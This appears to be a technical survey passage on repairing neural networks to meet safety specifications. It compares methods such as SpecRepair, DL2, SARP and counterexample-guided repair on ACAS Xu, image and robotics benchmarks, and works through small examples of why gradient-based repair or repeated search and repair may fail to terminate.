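On ACAS Xu, nRepair repaired one more case than SpecRepair and took a median of 10 seconds, while SpecRepair took minutes, but nRepair changed the networks much more. In the median case, its scores differed from the original scores by about 2,000 on average, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair. nRepair is designed only to get the order of the scores right, so anything that relies on their values would suffer.

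The medians don't show some bad results. One network that SpecRepair repaired and ERAN proved safe agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs. The 14.5% may be a misprint, because the network's scores moved by 0.15 on average, about as much as in other repaired networks that agreed with their originals on over 98% of inputs. If the figure is correct, the network is useless despite its valid safety proof.

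All the successes on ACAS Xu were on $\varphi_2$, which accounted for 33 of the 36 cases. None of the tools repaired the other three, which involved two other properties and a combination of five. SpecRepair was unsuccessful in eight cases. Six timed out, and ERAN returned no answer in the other two, so those two networks may be safe but have not been proved safe.

The results of DL2's penalty method depend heavily on the benchmark. DL2 repaired only 3 of 36 ACAS Xu networks and 10 of 100 MNIST cases, but it repaired all 100 CIFAR10 cases, 12 more than SpecRepair. Its accuracy on CIFAR10 was lower than SpecRepair's, though both tools raised accuracy above the network's original 58.6%, presumably because repair gave the network more training on its ordinary task.

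Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, who developed SpecRepair, think DL2 did badly on ACAS Xu because its built-in loss is meant for classification and its only stopping rule is a large number of iterations. The MNIST network had already been trained against small image changes, and they suspect DL2's search could not find useful counterexamples for it.

DL2 keeps the penalty's weight fixed during training, so the SpecRepair paper tested it with five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and counted the best result. On MNIST, one image needed a weight of 0.05, another needed 0.5, and for most images none of the five worked. Trying several weights also made DL2 about six times slower than SpecRepair on CIFAR10.

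Each successful repair on MNIST or CIFAR10 covers inputs near a single image. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also tested SpecRepair on several MNIST images at once. It succeeded on all ten groups of 10 images and three of the four groups of 25. The repaired networks had a median accuracy of about 93%, compared with 97.8% before repair. nRepair did not succeed on any of these groups.

### Letting the weight adapt

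A squared penalty can get close to the limit without an enormous weight if another term makes up for what it misses. The augmented Lagrangian method adds such a term, with a coefficient $\lambda$, called a multiplier, that changes between rounds of training. Bertsekas (1981), in *Augmented Lagrangian and Differentiable Exact Penalty Methods*, credits the original proposal to Hestenes and Powell in 1969. Applied to the earlier example with the squared penalty's weight fixed at 9, the loss is

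$$\theta^2 + \lambda(1-\theta) + 9\cdot\max(0,\, 1-\theta)^2.$$

The first round has $\lambda = 0$ and gives $\theta = 0.9$, as before. The method then increases $\lambda$ by the slope of the squared penalty, $18(1-\theta) = 18 \times 0.1 = 1.8$. Minimising again gives $\theta = 0.99$, the next update gives $\lambda = 1.98$, and the third round gives $\theta = 0.999$. A squared penalty alone would need a weight of 999 to get that close. As the rounds continue, $\lambda$ approaches 2, the weight at which the linear penalty began to work, so that weight doesn't have to be known in advance.

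Ramirez and colleagues tested a simpler related method that has only the multiplier term. On a classification task that required an average probability of 70% for one class, the method met the target over a wide range of settings, whereas none of the fixed weights they tried did. It also solved the cosine problem, but only with an added controller to damp oscillations in the multiplier.

*Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) presents SARP, a method for robots that uses an augmented Lagrangian. The group's earlier prosthesis work limited the network's output, the ankle angle. SARP can also limit the consequences of a network's output, such as a collision. The control network does not compute these consequences, so a separate predictive model estimates them. This model is differentiable, so training can use its gradients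 to change the controller's actions and lower the predicted violation.

With $v_c$ as the violation of constraint $c$, SARP's loss amounts to

$$J(\theta) + \sum_c \lambda_c v_c + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_c v_c^2,$$

where $J$ measures how far the new controller's actions are from the old one's. After each round, SARP raises the multipliers in proportion to the remaining violation and multiplies $\mu$ by a constant, 1.5 in the navigation test. It stops when every training sample passes a safety check.

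In that test, a simulated robot had to drive to rooms in a hospital without hitting anything. Majd and colleagues steered it by joystick for half an hour and trained a network to imitate their steering. They then let the robot wander for three hours to collect data for a model that predicts collisions from range-sensor readings. They repaired the controller once with the squared penalty alone and once with both the penalty and the multiplier.

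For comparison, they trained the same starting controller with two safe reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from trial and error in the simulator. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) accounts for the safety constraints in each update, and DDPG+SL passes the robot's actions through a filter that corrects dangerous ones. The table gives results over 200 test trajectories. A sample, one moment in a trajectory, counts as safe if no obstacle is within 0.3 metres. The baselines in the table received a reward only for reaching the goal.

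| Method | Trajectories that reached the goal | Safe samples | Hours of robot operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 68.7% | 74.4% | 0.5 |
| SARP, penalty only | 89.8% | 92.7% | 3.5 |
| SARP, Lagrangian | 98.1% | 97.8% | 3.5 |
| CPO, short training | 74.4% | 99.3% | 3.5 |
| DDPG+SL, short training | 78.2% | 99.8% | 6.5 |
| CPO, long training | 96.8% | 99.7% | 25.5 |
| DDPG+SL, long training | 94.1% | 99.9% | 24.5 |

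The multiplier cut the share of unsafe samples from 7.3% to 2.2% and got the robot to its goal more often, but all the baselines in the table were safer. With a reward that also tracked the distance to the goal, CPO after short training was slightly less safe than SARP, with 2.8% unsafe samples. SARP did reach more goals than any baseline, and it needed far less robot time than the ones that came close. The time saved matters more for a prosthesis than for a simulated robot, because every hour of trial and error with a prosthesis involves a person.

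Even 2.2% is a lot for a safety constraint, since one bad moment is enough to cause a collision. The check that ends SARP's repair covers only the training samples, and it relies on the predictive model to predict collisions. In these tests, a poor model hurt task performance more than safety. When its accuracy was below 96%, the robot reached fewer than 90% of its goals, but more than 94% of samples were still safe.

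Majd and colleagues also used SARP on a real prosthesis, to keep heel pressure below 50 newtons per square centimetre and, in a separate test, to limit how fast the ankle moves. On test data, the repairs fixed at least 99% of the unsafe samples, and both limits held when one person walked with the device. The error in the ankle angle rose by between 2% and 30% on samples that were already safe. SARP does not include a verifier, but they suggest running one over a wider range of inputs after the repair and adding any violations it finds to the training set.

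## Why training can leave its own counterexamples unrepaired

Majd and colleagues, who retrained and fine-tuned the prosthesis network, write that gradient methods "do not guarantee constraint satisfaction even for the discovered unsafe data points". Their method does guarantee it, because it gives the constraints to an exact solver as conditions that any solution must meet. If the solver returns new weights, the network is safe on the whole repair set.

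The claim is that no one can be sure, before training starts, that it will repair the counterexamples. This does not mean that training usually fails, and in their experiment it succeeded. Three things can stop gradient descent before it repairs the counterexamples, and a fourth makes the failure hard to interpret. Each appears in an example small enough to work out by hand.

### A low average can hide failures

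Training lowers a loss averaged over many samples, while a safety property has to hold on each one. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for one sample is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network picks a wrong class, that class has at least as much probability as the correct one. So $p$ is at most ½, and the loss on a misclassified sample is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

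Suppose the mean loss over 1,000 counterexamples has fallen to 0.01, for a total of 10. Each misclassified example contributes at least 0.693, and $10/0.693 \approx 14.4$, so the network may still misclassify up to 14 of them. Only a mean below about 0.0007 rules out every error. A higher mean does not prove that there are errors, because with ten classes a network can choose correctly while giving the right class a probability barely above 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3.

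Squared error has the same weakness. If the prosthesis has a target of 10 degrees for each of 1,000 samples, its mean squared error can be 0.01 even when one output is 13.2 degrees.

Minimising the number of failures would make more sense, but gradient descent cannot do that. A small change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Giving more weight to the samples that still fail, as SpecRepair does, increases their effect on the average loss. However, the extra weight helps only if the gradient for those samples is not zero.

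### Zero gradients

Take a network with one parameter, $N(x) = \max(0, \theta x)$, which must output at least 1 at $x = 1$. Any $\theta \ge 1$ will do. The network starts at $\theta = -1$, and the task loss is $(\theta + 1)^2$, the squared distance from the original parameter. The loss with a linear penalty is

$$(\theta+1)^2 + \mu\cdot\max\big(0,\; 1 - \max(0,\theta)\big).$$

At $\theta = -1$ the output is 0, so the violation is 1. Moving $\theta$ slightly up or down leaves the output at 0, so the penalty has zero slope. The task loss also has zero slope, because $\theta = -1$ is its minimum. Gradient descent therefore never changes $\theta$, however large $\mu$ is. If it started from $\theta = 0.5$ with $\mu = 5$, gradient descent on the same loss would bring $\theta$ up to about 1, so the outcome depends on where training starts.

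General theory does not rule this out. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that, for losses with the kinks and valleys that ReLU networks produce, the known general result is only that training converges to a stationary point, which is roughly a point where the gradient is zero, such as $\theta = -1$.

In larger networks, the penalty's gradient is seldom exactly zero. An ACAS Xu network, for example, adds a bias to each of its five scores in its last layer. If "clear of conflict" has the worst score on some input, lowering its bias always reduces the violation, so the gradient is not zero. But changing that bias shifts the score by the same amount on every input, including those the network got right, so the task loss's gradient opposes the change. A more selective repair has to go through the hidden units,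 and a unit that is off for the counterexample passes no gradient for it.

### Counterexamples that pull in opposite directions

Now let the network be $N(x) = \theta x$, and suppose it must output at least 1 at $x = 1$ and at most 1 at $x = 2$. One counterexample requires $\theta \ge 1$ and the other requires $\theta \le 0.5$, so no value satisfies both. Between 0.5 and 1, the squared penalties add up to

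$$(1-\theta)^2 + (2\theta - 1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 0.6$. The outputs there are 0.6 and 1.2, and both are unsafe. Either $\theta = 0.5$ or $\theta = 1$ would have repaired one of the two counterexamples, but the compromise repairs neither.

Linear penalties of equal weight do better and settle at $\theta = 0.5$, where only the counterexample at $x = 1$ fails. SpecRepair's rule would then double the weight of that counterexample until $\theta$ moved to 1. That would break the requirement at $x = 2$, whose weight would then double until $\theta$ moved back to 0.5. With no limit on the number of rounds, $\theta$ would alternate between the two values forever.

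The two requirements are compatible. A network that outputs 1 for every input meets both, and so does $\theta x + b$ with $\theta = 0$ and $b = 1$. But a model with a single parameter has too little freedom to satisfy them. Larger networks can have the same problem if the repair may change only part of them. For two of the prosthesis constraints, Majd and colleagues' exact solver found no repair that changed only the last layer.

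### What a failed run leaves open

In the last two examples, gradient descent converges with a violation remaining. A safe $\theta$ exists in only one of them, but the loss levels off in both, so watching the loss alone is not enough to tell whether a safe $\theta$ exists.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, connect this to hyperparameters, the settings such as step size and batch size that engineers choose before training. Gradient descent cannot rule out a better solution under other settings, so after a failed run, an engineer may have to try many combinations without knowing whether any can work.

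An exact solver can determine whether a repair exists for the specific problem it is given. Sotoudeh and Thakur's own method changes one layer at a time, in a modified architecture called a decoupled network. When they used it to correct an image classifier on 752 photographs, it found a repair in seven of the ten layers they tried and ran out of time on one. For each of the other two, it proved that no change to that layer would be enough. Those proofs do not rule out a repair that changes several layers at once.

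### Two kinds of fine-tuning, tested on their own repair sets

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with two fine-tuning baselines. Plain fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent until the network classifies every point in the repair set correctly. Their modified version is meant to protect the network's ordinary performance. It trains a single layer, adds a term to the loss that penalises changes to the weights, and stops once accuracy on a held-out 25% of the repair set begins to drop.

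They ran both on three tasks, using hyperparameters from a small manual search. The repair sets also included points the network already got right.

- **Photographs.** SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers, had to classify between 100 and 752 photographs from a collection that such networks often get wrong. It started with 18.6% of the 752 correct.
- **Foggy digits.** An MNIST classifier had to recognise handwritten digits at every density of fog, from none up to a fully fogged version. For each digit these images form a line in the input space. The baselines trained on points sampled from 10 to 100 such lines, between 1,730 and 16,024 points in all.
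- **ACAS Xu.** The network in which Katz and colleagues had found a violation of the eighth property had to satisfy it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input region. The property allows two advisories, so Sotoudeh and Thakur used the original network's scores to fix one of them as the target for each point.

In the table, efficacy is the share of the repair set that the network gets right after training. Drawdown is the number of percentage points of accuracy the network loses on unrelated inputs.

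| Task | Plain: efficacy | Plain: drawdown | Modified: efficacy | Modified: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100% in all 8 runs | 8.2 to 15.4 | 18.2% to 28% | none |
| Foggy digits | 100% in 7 of 8 runs | 3.2 to 56.0 where it succeeded | 56.1% to 71.3% | at most 1.9 |
| ACAS Xu | errors rose from 3 to 181 | 11.9 | errors rose from 3 to between 10 and 50 | under 1 |

Plain fine-tuning repaired its whole repair set in 15 of 17 runs, although the manual search had presumably excluded some settings that fail. Fine-tuning also made the network much worse on other inputs, because the stopping rule does not depend on them.

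The run that failed on the digits used 50 lines and a step size of 0.05. Its accuracy got stuck at little better than chance, and Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped it after 1,000 epochs, about half an hour. With a step size of 0.01, fine-tuning on the same number of lines succeeded in 0.8 seconds. Someone who tried only the larger step might have concluded that this network could not be repaired.

The modified version falls short of full efficacy largely because of how it is designed. Its stopping rule depends on the held-out quarter, so training can end while most of the other points are still wrong. The penalty on changes also pulls the weights back towards their old values. The photographs have no common feature for the network to learn, so learning some of them probably did little for the held-out ones, and training stopped early. The digits all share the fog, which may be why training got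 further on them. With all 752 photographs, one of the two settings finished at 18.2%, slightly below where the network had started.

Two cautions apply to these low figures. For the photographs, the table covers only the layer with the least drawdown, a choice that favours layers that training barely changed. Sotoudeh and Thakur also say that the modified version is not a valid repair method. Its results show what happens when training prioritises the old behaviour, but they don't measure the best that gradient descent can do.

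### The ACAS Xu run

The ACAS Xu result is the most striking of the three because the task looks easy. The original network misclassified only three of the more than 150,000 sampled points in the repair set. After 1,000 epochs and 78 minutes of plain fine-tuning, it misclassified 181. The paper does not report whether the original three were among the 181, so training may have repaired them and broken others. The fine-tuned network also misclassified 650 of 5,466 separate test points that the original had classified correctly.

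Sotoudeh and Thakur do not explain why training leaves some counterexamples unrepaired. Part of the reason may be that training minimizes an average loss. Three errors among 150,000 terms have almost no influence on that average, and even 181 errors are only about 0.1% of the set.

Their exact method found a repair that changed only the last layer and made the network satisfy the property at every point of all ten slices. No ReLU follows that layer, so the result is equivalent to an ordinary ACAS Xu network with new values for at most 255 of its 13,305 parameters. Plain fine-tuning could have changed those same parameters, along with all the others, but it did not find this repair or any other.

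### Repairs that existed and were missed

One run on one network is weak evidence. Boetius and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 100 linear regression models, each a straight line $y = ax + b$ with two parameters. These models are simple enough for an exact solver to determine whether each one can be repaired.

The lines belong to a learned database index, which predicts where a number (a "key") sits in a sorted list. Boetius and colleagues generated lists of 190,000 random integers between 0 and a million. For each list, a small neural network sends each key to one of ten lines, and that line predicts the key's position. The property requires the prediction to be within 100 positions of the true one for every key the line handles and for the integers between that key and its neighbours. A second version allows an error of 150.

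Over any interval, a straight line is furthest from a fixed value at one of the two ends. Checking both ends of the interval around each key is therefore enough, and the property becomes a finite list of linear inequalities in $a$ and $b$. The training loss, mean squared error, is quadratic in $a$ and $b$, so a quadratic programming solver can minimise it under these constraints. The solver either finds the line with the lowest loss that satisfies the property or shows that no line satisfies it.

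Boetius and colleagues compared this with two methods that alternate between finding counterexamples and removing them. Ouroboros, by Tan and colleagues, adds the counterexamples to the training data and refits the line. SpecRepair adds linear penalties and trains by gradient descent. The table gives the share of models that satisfied the property at the end.

| Method | Error bound 100 | Error bound 150 |
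|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

With a bound of 100, no line works for 28 of the 100 models, so failure was the right result for those. A solution existed for each of the other 72, but SpecRepair missed 14 and Ouroboros missed 42. Those 72 include models that satisfied the property from the start, so the success rates on models that needed repair were lower than 58 out of 72 and 30 out of 72.

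In each of at most five rounds, Ouroboros uses a formula instead of gradient descent to compute the line with the lowest mean squared error. It reaches the exact minimum of its loss but still violates the property, because minimizing the average error does not guarantee an acceptable largest error. Gradient descent therefore does not explain the whole gap.

A smaller case shows how this happens. Suppose a model predicts a single constant for ten samples, nine with the value 0 and one with the value 4, and every prediction must be within 2 of the true value. Predicting 2 works, but the least-squares answer is the average, 0.4, which is 3.6 away from the tenth sample. Adding another copy of that sample in each round raises the average, but it is only 1.6 after five rounds, still 2.4 away, and takes eight rounds to reach 2.

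SpecRepair did use gradient descent, but on a problem without bad stationary points. When the model is a straight line, the loss and the penalties are both convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. If a safe line exists, a large enough penalty weight therefore makes the minimum a safe line. The 14 misses must come from how the method was run: 150 iterations of gradient descent per training run, at most two rounds of repair, and a step size of $10^{-13}$.

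That step size is presumably tiny because the keys are so large. If a key of several hundred thousand enters the model unscaled, the loss is hundreds of billions of times more sharply curved in the slope $a$ than in the intercept $b$. A step small enough for $a$ then leaves $b$ almost unchanged after 150 iterations. Large penalty weights can cause the same ill-conditioning. Rescaling the keys or training for longer might have closed some of the gap. Boetius and colleagues' figures show that a standard repair method, with settings chosen in good faith, can miss repairs even on a model with two parameters.

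### What the theorems on wide networks promise

The conflict between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ arose because the model had too little freedom. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training samples, and several theorems show that gradient descent brings the training loss of a wide enough network to zero. If every counterexample has a safe target, zero loss means they are all repaired. These theorems therefore seem to refute Majd and colleagues' claim.

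Du and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, where training adjusts only that layer. The loss is squared error on $n$ samples. All inputs have length 1, no two of them are parallel, the targets are bounded, and the initial weights are random. Let $u(t)$ be the list of the network's $n$ outputs after training for time $t$, and $y$ the list of targets. If $m$ is at least of the order of $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

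$$\|u(t) - y\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|u(0) - y\|^2.$$

The error shrinks exponentially. This version assumes infinitely small training steps, and a companion result covers steps of ordinary size.

The number $\lambda_0$ comes from an $n \times n$ table called a Gram matrix, $H$. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the inner product of the gradients of outputs $i$ and $j$ with respect to the weights, so it measures how much a step that corrects sample $j$ also moves the output for sample $i$. During training the outputs change according to

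$$\frac{du}{dt} = H\,(y - u).$$

If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above zero, every possible combination of errors shrinks. Du and colleagues show that this eigenvalue starts out positive if no two inputs are parallel and the network is wide enough. They also show that in a very wide network no single unit's weights have to move far, so $H$ stays close to its initial value throughout training. $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that the initial $H$ approaches as the width grows.

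Both of the small examples above break this condition. In the example with the zero gradient, the output at $x = 1$ does not respond to $\theta$ at all, so $H = 0$. In the conflict example, the gradients of the two outputs are 1 and 2, which gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $H$ has an eigenvalue of zero. With targets of 1 for both samples, the errors left at $\theta = 0.6$ are 0.4 and −0.2, and multiplying $H$ by these errors gives zero. The inputs 1 and 2 are also parallel, which the theorem excludes.

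### How wide is wide enough

For 100 samples, $n^6$ is a trillion hidden units, before any constants. The hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network have 50. Later theorems cover deeper networks and ask for less:

- Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, train all the layers. The required width grows as $n^4$ times a factor exponential in the depth. For residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, it grows as $n^4$ times the square of the depth. The proof needs a smooth activation function, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks.
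- *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2018) does cover deep ReLU networks. Gradient descent from random weights can reach zero training error if the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of samples, the depth and the inverse of the distance that separates the samples.
- Such polynomials can be enormous. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, cite a requirement of order $n^{24}$ from earlier work, call such conditions very stringent and prove a milder one.
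- Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, require only that the number of parameters grow in proportion to the number of samples. They prove that nobody can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

Some real networks can meet a requirement like Kawaguchi and Huang's. SqueezeNet had nearly 1,000 parameters for each of the 752 photographs, and it learned all of them through plain fine-tuning. The ACAS Xu network had fewer than one parameter for every ten samples. Both results fit the theory, but having too few parameters cannot fully explain the ACAS Xu failure, because changing only the last layer could have repaired the network.

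The theorems also concern a somewhat different task from repair. Du and colleagues' proofs start from random weights, as retraining does, while fine-tuning starts from already trained weights. The proofs use squared error with a fixed target for each sample, whereas the penalty methods sum a task loss and a violation, which may conflict. The loss also only approaches zero, so the targets need some margin. If the limit is 10 degrees and every target is 8, a total squared error below 4 makes every sample safe. If the targets are exactly 10, any positive error could leave a sample over the limit.

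Proving that a network with zero loss exists is also easier than proving that training will find it. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (Chen and G., 2025) constructs such networks directly, without gradient descent, for training data in general position. It also shows that adding layers can make gradient descent less efficient, because the matrix of output gradients can lose rank, which is equivalent to $H$ having a zero eigenvalue.

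Majd and colleagues' statement is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover all gradient training. Retraining a sufficiently wide network from random weights, with safe targets that leave a margin, is guaranteed with high probability to make it safe on the repair set. But none of the repair experiments above shows that its network meets these conditions.

In practice, fitting the training data is rarely the hard part for large networks. Du and colleagues cite an earlier finding that networks can reach zero training loss even when the labels are random. Zero loss on the counterexamples therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything that carries over to other inputs, because it may have simply memorised them.

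### Training until every sample passes

A more practical response to Majd and colleagues is to keep training until every sample passes, as they did themselves, without first proving that this will work. If the run ends, every input in the repair set has passed, so an earlier proof would add nothing for those inputs.

However, the run may not end. Someone then has to decide when to give up, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did twice, without knowing whether the next epoch would have worked.

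Even when a run does end, the resulting network may be bad. With ten lines of foggy digits and a step size of 0.05, plain fine-tuning got every sampled point right after 0.4 seconds, but accuracy on ordinary digits dropped from 96.5% to 40.5%. The network was also shown to be correct only on the 1,730 sampled foggy images, while the requirement applied to every density of fog along each line.

Some methods with a stated guarantee also depend on whether the run finishes. *WARP* (2026) repairs transformers, the kind of network behind language models. In each round, it approximates the effect of a weight change by a linear function, solves a quadratic program for the best change, and starts again from the new weights. Its main theorem guarantees that, if this process converges within a set number of rounds, the network classifies every sample in the repair set correctly by a chosen margin. A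 second theorem covers samples whose classification should stay the same, but it holds only as far as the linear approximation is accurate, so the finished network has to be checked on those samples. The guarantee for the repair set is stronger than anything plain fine-tuning offers, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the process will converge.

If a single repair fails, an engineer can change the settings and try again. This is less practical for methods that alternate between searching for counterexamples and removing them, because they repeat the removal step many times and each removal must finish before the next search can begin.

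## Whether repeated search and repair ends with a safe network

Suppose every removal succeeds, so that after each round of training the network behaves correctly on all the counterexamples found so far. Others may remain elsewhere in the input set. The usual response is to search again, and Boetius and colleagues study the resulting loop under the name counterexample-guided repair. With $J$ as the measure of task performance and $f$ as the satisfaction function, it runs as follows:

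1. Find the parameters $\theta$ that minimise $J(\theta)$ while keeping $f(N_\theta(x^{(i)})) \ge 0$ for every input in the repair set. At the start the repair set is empty, so this gives the network that ordinary training would produce.
2. Run a verifier to find the input in $X$ with the lowest value of $f$.
3. If that value is non-negative, stop. Otherwise add the input to the repair set and go back to step 1.

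Many of the methods described so far, including SpecRepair and adversarial training, are versions of this loop. They differ mainly in how they remove the counterexamples.

### If the loop stops, the network is safe

The loop stops only when the verifier has proved that $f \ge 0$ on all of $X$, which is the definition of satisfying the property.

If each removal really finds the lowest $J$ that the repair set allows, the network is also the best safe one available. The repair set imposes only some of the constraints of the full problem, so no safe network can have a lower $J$ than the best network for the repair set. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) applies the same reasoning to engineering designs that must work under every possible variation in their parameters. Even before the loop in that paper stops, each round gives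 a lower bound on the objective value of any robust design.

All this depends on step 2. Mutapcic and Boyd point out that if the search for the worst case is only approximate, one can't be sure whether a given solution meets the constraints. The verifier must also be able to handle the repaired network. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) compares several repair methods for controllers, including REASSURE, which adds a small patch network for the unsafe regions. The verifier did not support the resulting type of network, so the patched controller got no certificate.

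Safety on stopping is therefore settled, given a sound verifier. What remains is whether the loop stops.

### Models whose worst inputs lie at corners

For some simple models, repeated search and repair always ends with the property satisfied. One example is a linear model with a linear satisfaction function and a box as the input set. A linear function on a box reaches its lowest value at a corner, so the verifier can always return a corner. If that corner is already in the repair set, the last removal made $f$ non-negative there. Since this is the lowest value in the box, the loop stops. A box with five inputs has $2^5 = 32$ corners, so the loop makes at most 32 removals.

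Boetius and colleagues prove this for any $J$ and for any closed, bounded input set with flat sides. The theorem covers linear regression and also deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. It does not cover $\varphi_2$, even for a linear model, because the satisfaction function of $\varphi_2$ contains a maximum, and a maximum of linear functions can have its lowest point in the middle of the box. (A property that joins linear conditions by "and" causes no trouble, because one can split it into separate properties.)

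They prove a similar theorem for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron. Such a neuron isn't linear, but when one input changes and the others stay fixed, its output only rises or only falls. We can therefore move any worst input in the box along each coordinate in turn, in the direction in which $f$ does not increase, until it reaches a side of the box. The point ends up at a corner where $f$ is no higher than at the start, so that corner is also a worst input. The earlier counting argument then applies as long as the verifier returns that corner.

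Two neurons are enough to break the argument. The network

$$\sigma(x - b) + \sigma(b - x) = |x - b|$$

has its lowest output at $x = b$, which can be anywhere in the input range. The point also moves whenever training changes the bias $b$, so there is no fixed, finite list of places where the worst counterexample can be.

### A loop that runs away

If the input set is unbounded, the loop can go on forever. Boetius and colleagues' simplest example has one parameter, $\theta$, and two outputs, $\sigma(-\theta)$ and $\sigma(\theta - x)$. The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number $x$, and the objective is $J(\theta) = \sigma(-\theta)$, which is zero for every $\theta \ge 0$.

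Suppose the search starts at $\theta = 0$. Both outputs are 0 at $x = 0$, so this input is a counterexample, and no other input gives a lower sum. To remove it, $\theta$ must be at least 1 or at most −1. $J$ penalizes negative values but not positive ones, so the removal step sets, say, $\theta = 1$. Now $x = 1$ is a worst counterexample, and removing it leads to $\theta = 2$. The next counterexample is $x = 2$, which leads to $\theta = 3$, and so on.

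No positive $\theta$ is safe, because some $x$ is always larger. The best safe value is $\theta = -1$, where the first output alone is 1. Each round moves $\theta$ further from this value, even though every removal is optimal and every counterexample is the worst possible.

The example is artificial. Boetius and colleagues also give a two-parameter version in which the loop may or may not stop, depending on which of several equally good solutions the removal step picks. For a standard fully connected network, they show non-termination only for repairs that are allowed to change a single parameter. Real specifications, including $\varphi_2$, nearly always have bounded inputs.

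### Bounded inputs

Boetius and colleagues could not prove that the loop always stops for neural networks with bounded input sets, nor could they find a case in which it doesn't. The corner argument can't show that it stops, because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move when the network is repaired. The runaway example doesn't apply either, since its counterexamples have to grow without limit and a bounded set prevents that.

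A bounded input set does not ensure termination for every kind of model, however. Let the model be

$$N_\theta(x) = x^2 - 2\theta x + 2,$$

which must be non-negative for every $x$ between 0 and 2, and let $J(\theta) = (\theta - 2)^2$, so that training starts from $\theta = 2$. For $\theta$ between 0 and 2, the lowest output is at $x = \theta$ and equals $2 - \theta^2$. The model is therefore safe up to $\theta = \sqrt 2 \approx 1.41421$, and that is the solution.

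At $\theta = 2$ the worst counterexample is $x = 2$. Requiring $N_\theta(2) \ge 0$ means $6 - 4\theta \ge 0$, so the best remaining value is $\theta = 1.5$. The next counterexample, $x = 1.5$, brings $\theta$ down to 1.41667, and the one after that to 1.414216. Each round replaces $\theta$ by $\theta/2 + 1/\theta$, which is Newton's method for computing $\sqrt 2$. The values approach $\sqrt 2$ but always stay slightly too large. After the third removal the violation is only about 0.000006, but the verifier will still find a counterexample in every round.

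This model is a polynomial, so it does not settle the question for ReLU networks. But it does show how repeated search and repair could fail with bounded inputs. The parameters converge to a limit that is safe, but every network in the sequence is unsafe.

Mathematicians have long known the loop as the Blankenship and Falk algorithm, a method for problems with infinitely many constraints. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) states the standard convergence theorem. If the initial constraints confine the solution to a closed and bounded set, the algorithm either stops at an optimal solution or produces a sequence whose limit points are all optimal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will stop. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023)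 notes that the algorithm may never produce a solution that meets all the constraints, and that practical methods add a separate technique for generating one.

The question appears to be still open for neural networks. Later theory has addressed a related question, how hard it is to decide whether a repair exists. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks whether changing at most $k$ parameters can make a network satisfy a property. If the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem lies in $\Sigma_2^P$, a complexity class one level above NP that contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works for every input?". If the values can be any real numbers, Wurm can only place the problem in a class that is thought to be harder, because the unknown weights multiply one another across layers. These results limit how hard it can be to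 decide whether a repair exists, but they don't establish whether repeated search and repair would find one.

### When the verifier returns any counterexample

The theorems for linear models and single neurons assume that the verifier returns the worst counterexample. Most verifiers instead stop at the first violation they find, which is enough to show that a network is unsafe. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers and show that, with them, the search-and-repair loop can run forever even for a linear model with a single parameter.

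The model is $N_\theta(x) = \theta - x$. It must be non-negative for every $x$ in $[0, 1]$, and $J(\theta) = |\theta|$. The solution is $\theta = 1$.

Training without constraints gives $\theta = 0$, and now every $x$ above 0 is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier returns $x = 1/6$. The smallest $\theta$ that removes it is $1/6$. Next the verifier returns $1/4$, so $\theta$ becomes $1/4$, and after that $3/10$, $1/3$ and so on, following the rule

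$$x^{(N)} = \frac12 - \frac{1}{N+2}.$$

Each of these inputs is a genuine counterexample when the verifier returns it, because it is slightly larger than the current $\theta$. After 100 rounds, $\theta$ is about 0.490. It approaches $1/2$ but never passes that value, so all inputs between $1/2$ and 1 remain unsafe.

If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, the loop needs one removal. At $\theta = 0$ the worst counterexample is $x = 1$, where the output is lowest. Removing it gives $\theta = 1$, and the next verifier run finds no counterexample.

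This failure is worse than the one in the $\sqrt 2$ example, because even the limit is unsafe. But it occurs only if the verifier returns a very unhelpful sequence. If the verifier ever returned $x = 1$, the loop would stop. The example rules out a general guarantee for early-exit verifiers, but it doesn't show how often such sequences occur.

### Two separate places to fail

Every result so far assumes that step 1 succeeds, meaning that the new parameters satisfy all the constraints collected up to that point. Gradient training does not ensure this, so a repair run can fail because a removal never finishes. It can also fail because the verifier keeps finding new counterexamples even though each removal finishes.

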